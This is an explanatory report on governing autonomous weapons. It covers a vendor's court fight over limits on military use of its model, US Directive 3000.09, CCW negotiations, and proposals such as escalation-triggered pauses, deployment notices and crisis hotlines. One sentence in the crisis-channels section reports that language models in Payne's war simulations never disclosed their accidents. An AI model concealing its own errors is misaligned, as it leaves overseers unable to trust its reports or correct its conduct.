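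Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not decided, though Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected it to agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the designation under the second statute stands.

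### Should vendors set limits on military use?

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether suppliers ought to set such limits.

One argument for limits is that a model's maker has seen it fail in ways the buyer has not. Aircraft makers set maximum speeds and weights for similar reasons. Victims can rarely sue suppliers after an attack, so a supplier's refusal beforehand may be one of the few outside checks. A government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. But the argument that the maker knows more about the model's failures depends on the quality of the maker's tests. Anthropic bases its claim that Claude is unreliable for this purpose on its own training and testing, which the courts did not assess.

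The argument against vendors' limits is that governments answer to voters and courts for their use of force, while a company answers mainly to its owners. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects to the uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty would grow with the number of suppliers. If the four companies in the truck case each banned different uses, a commander would have to interpret and follow all four lists. It is not obvious, for example, whether a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a Phalanx gun in its automatic mode.

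A supplier could instead state the conditions in which it has tested its product and warn against using it in others. This would leave the decision to the commander, and having the warning on record would help the supplier meet the third *Boyle* condition. This approach would not satisfy a company that considers a use wrong even if its product works perfectly, or one that expects commanders to ignore the warning.

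A ban in a contract also depends on the buyer to comply. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and could not directly see how the department was using Claude, so it might never have found out if officials had broken either one.

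## State policy and treaty talks: rules for human control and escalation

Governments can limit autonomous weapons through their own policies or by agreement with one another. So far they have accepted more limits in internal policies and non-binding texts than in treaties. Very few of these limits deal with how two sides' weapons react to each other.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Directive 3000.09 does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and then let the software find the targets.

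The testing rules are more specific. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures such as jamming. They must test it again after any changes, including changes from machine learning. Testers can imitate a Chinese swarm but can't run its actual software.

An autonomous weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request new instructions. A drone without a link can't request them, so it must stop when it reaches either limit, but it may continue without contact until then. The directive sets no maximum for either limit, and a commander could intend a 12-hour search of 500 square kilometres.

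Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. Supervised systems, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt. Since 2023, supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects such as drones and missiles have also been exempt. The 2023 exemption removes the reviews where they could be useful, because drones that automatically return fire during a patrol are a likely source of inadvertent escalation.

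The directive is a policy, so the department can rewrite it unless Congress puts the directive's standard into law, as a Senate committee proposed in June 2026. The department has also been trying to move faster. In a January 2026 memo quoted in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military's use of AI. Officials in a hurry could see a senior review as one of those barriers.

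### What the CCW states have agreed

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW after deciding in 2013 to hold informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should also assess risks during design, testing and deployment, and protect the weapons against hacking and false data. The principles do not specify how much control a person must have.

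The CCW's expert group adopted a longer set of "elements" by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents, describes the main measures. States should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should suitably limit each operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The elements repeat that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

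The definition of an autonomous weapon in the elements excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific targets and the timing. According to an unofficial machine transcript from the UN, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the last day that a "specific group of targets" means one that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. He said that if they choose only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition may therefore not cover a system whose lone supervisor picks out ten launchers on a screen and approves one attack on all ten. It does cover a swarm that the supervisor orders to destroy any launchers in a square of the map.

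The group agreed on the wording but not on what it meant. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep a draft point under which only a person could change a weapon's targets and mission limits. A strict reading of that point could stop the drones in a swarm from reassigning targets among themselves. Türkiye put on record that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a person had already authorised, and that "control" does not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase.

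The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Austria's delegate complaining that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the later conference that the experts had only confirmed general principles and had not agreed on specific prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support, but the final text left it out. The ICRC (2026) also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. These include a tank wherever it is, but not a farm truck, even one carrying ammunition. The rule would therefore have protected the refugee convoy in the earlier hypothetical case, provided the software could tell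 one kind of truck from another.

Neither the 2019 principles nor in den Bosch's summary of the September elements mentions swarms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of the elements, defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". That could cover a whole swarm together with its orchestrator, in which case the limits on area and duration would apply to the group as well as to each drone. But none of the measures described by in den Bosch or 日本時事新聞 covers how rival systems respond to each other or how allies should test their systems together.

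### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding protocol quickly. The United States wanted a non-binding document.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
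|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of member states | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | A document whose legal nature remains open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

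The conference endorsed the elements and gave the expert group two years to turn them into a document. The group must also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision goes further than the previous mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), although it does not contain the word "negotiate". The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. Any member state can still block a recommendation for a protocol, because the group works by consensus.

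Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger outcome. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says Russia blocked formal negotiations. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says advocacy groups blamed mainly Russia, but that activists also accused the United States. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The final document names no objector. These accounts are compatible because one objection is enough to stop a proposal, and several states can oppose it.

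States had been more willing to support negotiations at the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in its disarmament committee to urge CCW members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower count for the Geneva conference, partly because fewer countries belong to the CCW. The two counts also measure different things, because a country can vote to negotiate "an instrument" without wanting it to be binding.

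Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The conference also failed to agree on its own agenda and rules of procedure, so a dispute over weapons looks even harder to settle by 2028.

### Should the rules be binding?

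Supporters of a treaty argue that vague common principles will leave every country with its own interpretation. Austria's delegate warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches". This would be a practical problem in a coalition. If one partner thinks "control" means approving each target and another thinks it means approving the mission, their shared swarm would have to follow the stricter partner's rule to satisfy both. A treaty could also create duties that a state would be responsible for breaching even when no officer had committed a crime.

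Supporters can cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in war. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026. Lasers were an easier case, however, because armies could give up those designed to blind people without losing much. Commanders expect far more from autonomous drones, and several countries are already buying them.

The United States argued in a working paper that states could update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia made a similar case at the September meeting and said each state should decide how to exercise control. The claim about civilians may be right, but nobody has published the error rates needed to test it. The American timetable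 weakens the argument about speed. The United States proposed a first version by the end of 2029, while the seven states wanted a draft protocol in 2027, although ratification would have added years.

The best argument against a quick treaty may be that it would bind only the countries that joined. Campaigners who could not get bans on landmines and cluster bombs through the CCW won separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Those treaties still reduced the number of countries using the weapons, and a similar one could protect civilians from its members' swarms. It would do much less to prevent a flash war, because the forces most likely to confront each other with large swarms would not be bound by it.

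### The 2026 declaration on military AI

Major powers may reject even a non-binding text. In February 2026 a summit in Spain on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a declaration, *Pathways to Action*. Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. The declaration was meant to put earlier principles into practice, with recommendations from an expert commission. The commission wanted people to remain responsible from design to use, and AI never to authorise a nuclear strike.

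The United States had signed the previous summit's text in 2024, and China had endorsed the 2023 one. Their refusals to endorse this declaration therefore look like a retreat, but it covered military AI in general, and either government might have objected to a part unrelated to weapons. The US refusal also weakens the argument the United States made in Geneva nine months later, that the way to get states to act on a text is to make it non-binding.

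### Automatic pauses

States that disagree about human control may still want to avoid a war started by a malfunction. Cold War rivals developed confidence-building measures, which include notifications, rules of behaviour and regular meetings. Such a measure is easier to adopt if it helps a state even when no other state follows it, if the other side can see what that state is doing, and if cheating brings little advantage.

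After the 2010 stock-market crash, American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, army officer Kyle Brown and two academics propose a military version. They argue that having a person oversee each side's weapons may only delay escalation unless something can stop both sides. A treaty would require military AI systems to monitor an "escalation metric", calculated from changes such as growth in the number of combatants, new fronts and a wider range of weapons. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks, while reconnaissance continued.

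Each side would have to calculate the metric from its own sensors, and their results would differ. If the limit were 100 drones and one side counted 90 while the other counted 110, only one side would pause. The inputs that Brown and his colleagues suggest also change slowly. A new front might take days to open, but two swarms might escalate within a minute, so a useful trigger would have to measure something that changes faster, such as launches per second.

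A country could gain a lot by evading or breaking an agreement to pause attacks. Suppose both sides agree to stop attacking for five minutes whenever either launches more than 20 drones in a minute. A country could launch 20 every minute, or 1,200 an hour, without triggering the pause. It could also ignore a pause and attack for five minutes while the other side holds back. Interceptors could keep working during the pause to reduce that advantage. Brown and his colleagues accept that defenders may lose some battles, because they consider a wider war worse, but a government losing territory might not agree.

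Inspectors would struggle to check such a system in advance. They would need access to weapons software, and Türkiye told the CCW's experts that nothing in their report should require states to share source code. Even if a country allowed an inspection, it could install different software the next day. Brown and his colleagues cite the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but a chemical stockpile is much harder to replace quickly than software.

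A state could adopt a simpler pause without a treaty by programming its swarm to stop after ten attacks until a person approved more. An enemy could exploit this by sending ten cheap decoys to use up the permitted attacks just before the real assault, so the limit would suit a border patrol better than a base under fire.

### Limits on time and area

A state also benefits from limiting where and for how long its own weapons operate. The US directive and the CCW elements both call for such limits, but neither gives a specific number.

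Limits on area and time work best together. A drone can enforce an area limit only if it measures its position correctly, and an enemy sending false satellite signals could lead it across a border while its software still placed it inside the permitted area. A timer does not depend on those signals. In still air, a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and whose permission to attack expires after 12 minutes cannot attack anything more than 20 kilometres from where the timer started.

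Two countries could agree to keep all their drones at least 20 kilometres from a ceasefire line. Each could see whether the other's drones entered this zone, though it couldn't see a timer inside a drone. The rule would have to cover unarmed drones too, because radar seldom shows whether a small drone is carrying a bomb. A country that broke the rule would gain up to 12 minutes of surprise with these drones. Countries that followed it would see less of what was happening across the line, which could make them nervous.

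Exclusion zones around nuclear forces might prevent the worst outcomes. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state is less likely to automate its nuclear forces dangerously if it is confident they could survive a first strike. Drones that follow mobile missile launchers or submarines could undermine that confidence. But a government can't ask a rival to keep away from its hidden submarines without revealing roughly where they are, so exclusion zones would suit fixed bases better.

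### Notice of autonomous deployments

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned launch and impact areas. Countries could give similar notice of drone swarms, including how many drones they plan to deploy, where and when, and whether a person must approve each attack.

A country can benefit from giving such notice even if its neighbour gives none, because the neighbour is less likely to mistake a patrol for an attack. But an enemy can also use the notice to work out where to aim its jammers. Countries might therefore accept the practice for peacetime exercises and abandon it once fighting seemed close, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

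Satellites can detect a missile launch, so lying about one in a notice is risky. A rival might likewise count the drones in a patrol and compare the number with the notice, but it could not check whether a person had to approve their attacks. A dishonest country could announce a supervised patrol and then switch it to automatic fire, or use an announced exercise to move a swarm into position. Notices should therefore reassure a rival about visible facts, such as numbers and locations, more than about human control.

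### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres by their warships and aircraft. Under it, crews had to keep clear of each other and could not simulate attacks by pointing weapons at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to discuss complaints. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on this one, as a forum for countries to share information about deployments of military systems that use machine learning. The United States and China could build it on their existing talks about maritime incidents.

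An agreement could also include rules for the machines themselves. If two drone boats approach each other head-on at 30 knots each, they cover the last 500 metres between them in about 16 seconds. That is too little time for a useful phone call, so both boats would need compatible rules already in their software, such as which way to turn and when to switch off a targeting radar.

Rules about movement are easier to check than rules about software. Ships, aircraft and coastal radars can record an unsafe approach, and officers can compare the recordings later. A boat that follows the rule alone can still reduce the chance of a collision, but both boats must follow it for their movements to be predictable. Cheating would seldom win a battle, but it could give a country control of a disputed place. If one country's boats always give way, the other can push them out of a strait without firing.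 The agreement would therefore need to let a boat hold its position safely or call for a person, instead of always turning back.

### Crisis channels

Of these measures, only talking can help after an accident. The language models in Payne's simulations never disclosed their accidents, but a government can use a crisis channel to explain itself quickly and privately. This can't stop an exchange of fire that lasts a minute, but it might keep a war from following.

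Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites that agreement as evidence of a shared interest in avoiding inadvertent war, but it does not cover swarms of conventionally armed drones. The new channel would help in an incident involving such a swarm only if it quickly reached the commanders who could ground the drones.

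A crisis hotline can work only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. By contrast, the ceasefire between India and Pakistan in May 2025 followed a call between their directors of military operations, on a line that the two armies had used for decades.

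A government could also lie, for example by calling a deliberate strike a malfunction so that its victim delays retaliation. The victim can partly test the claim. The explanation is easier to believe if the attacking country grounds its remaining drones within the hour and hands over a log whose hashes match codes it lodged with a neutral party before the strike. If more drones arrive while its officials are apologising, the victim has lost an hour in which it could have responded, and it will not trust that government's next call.
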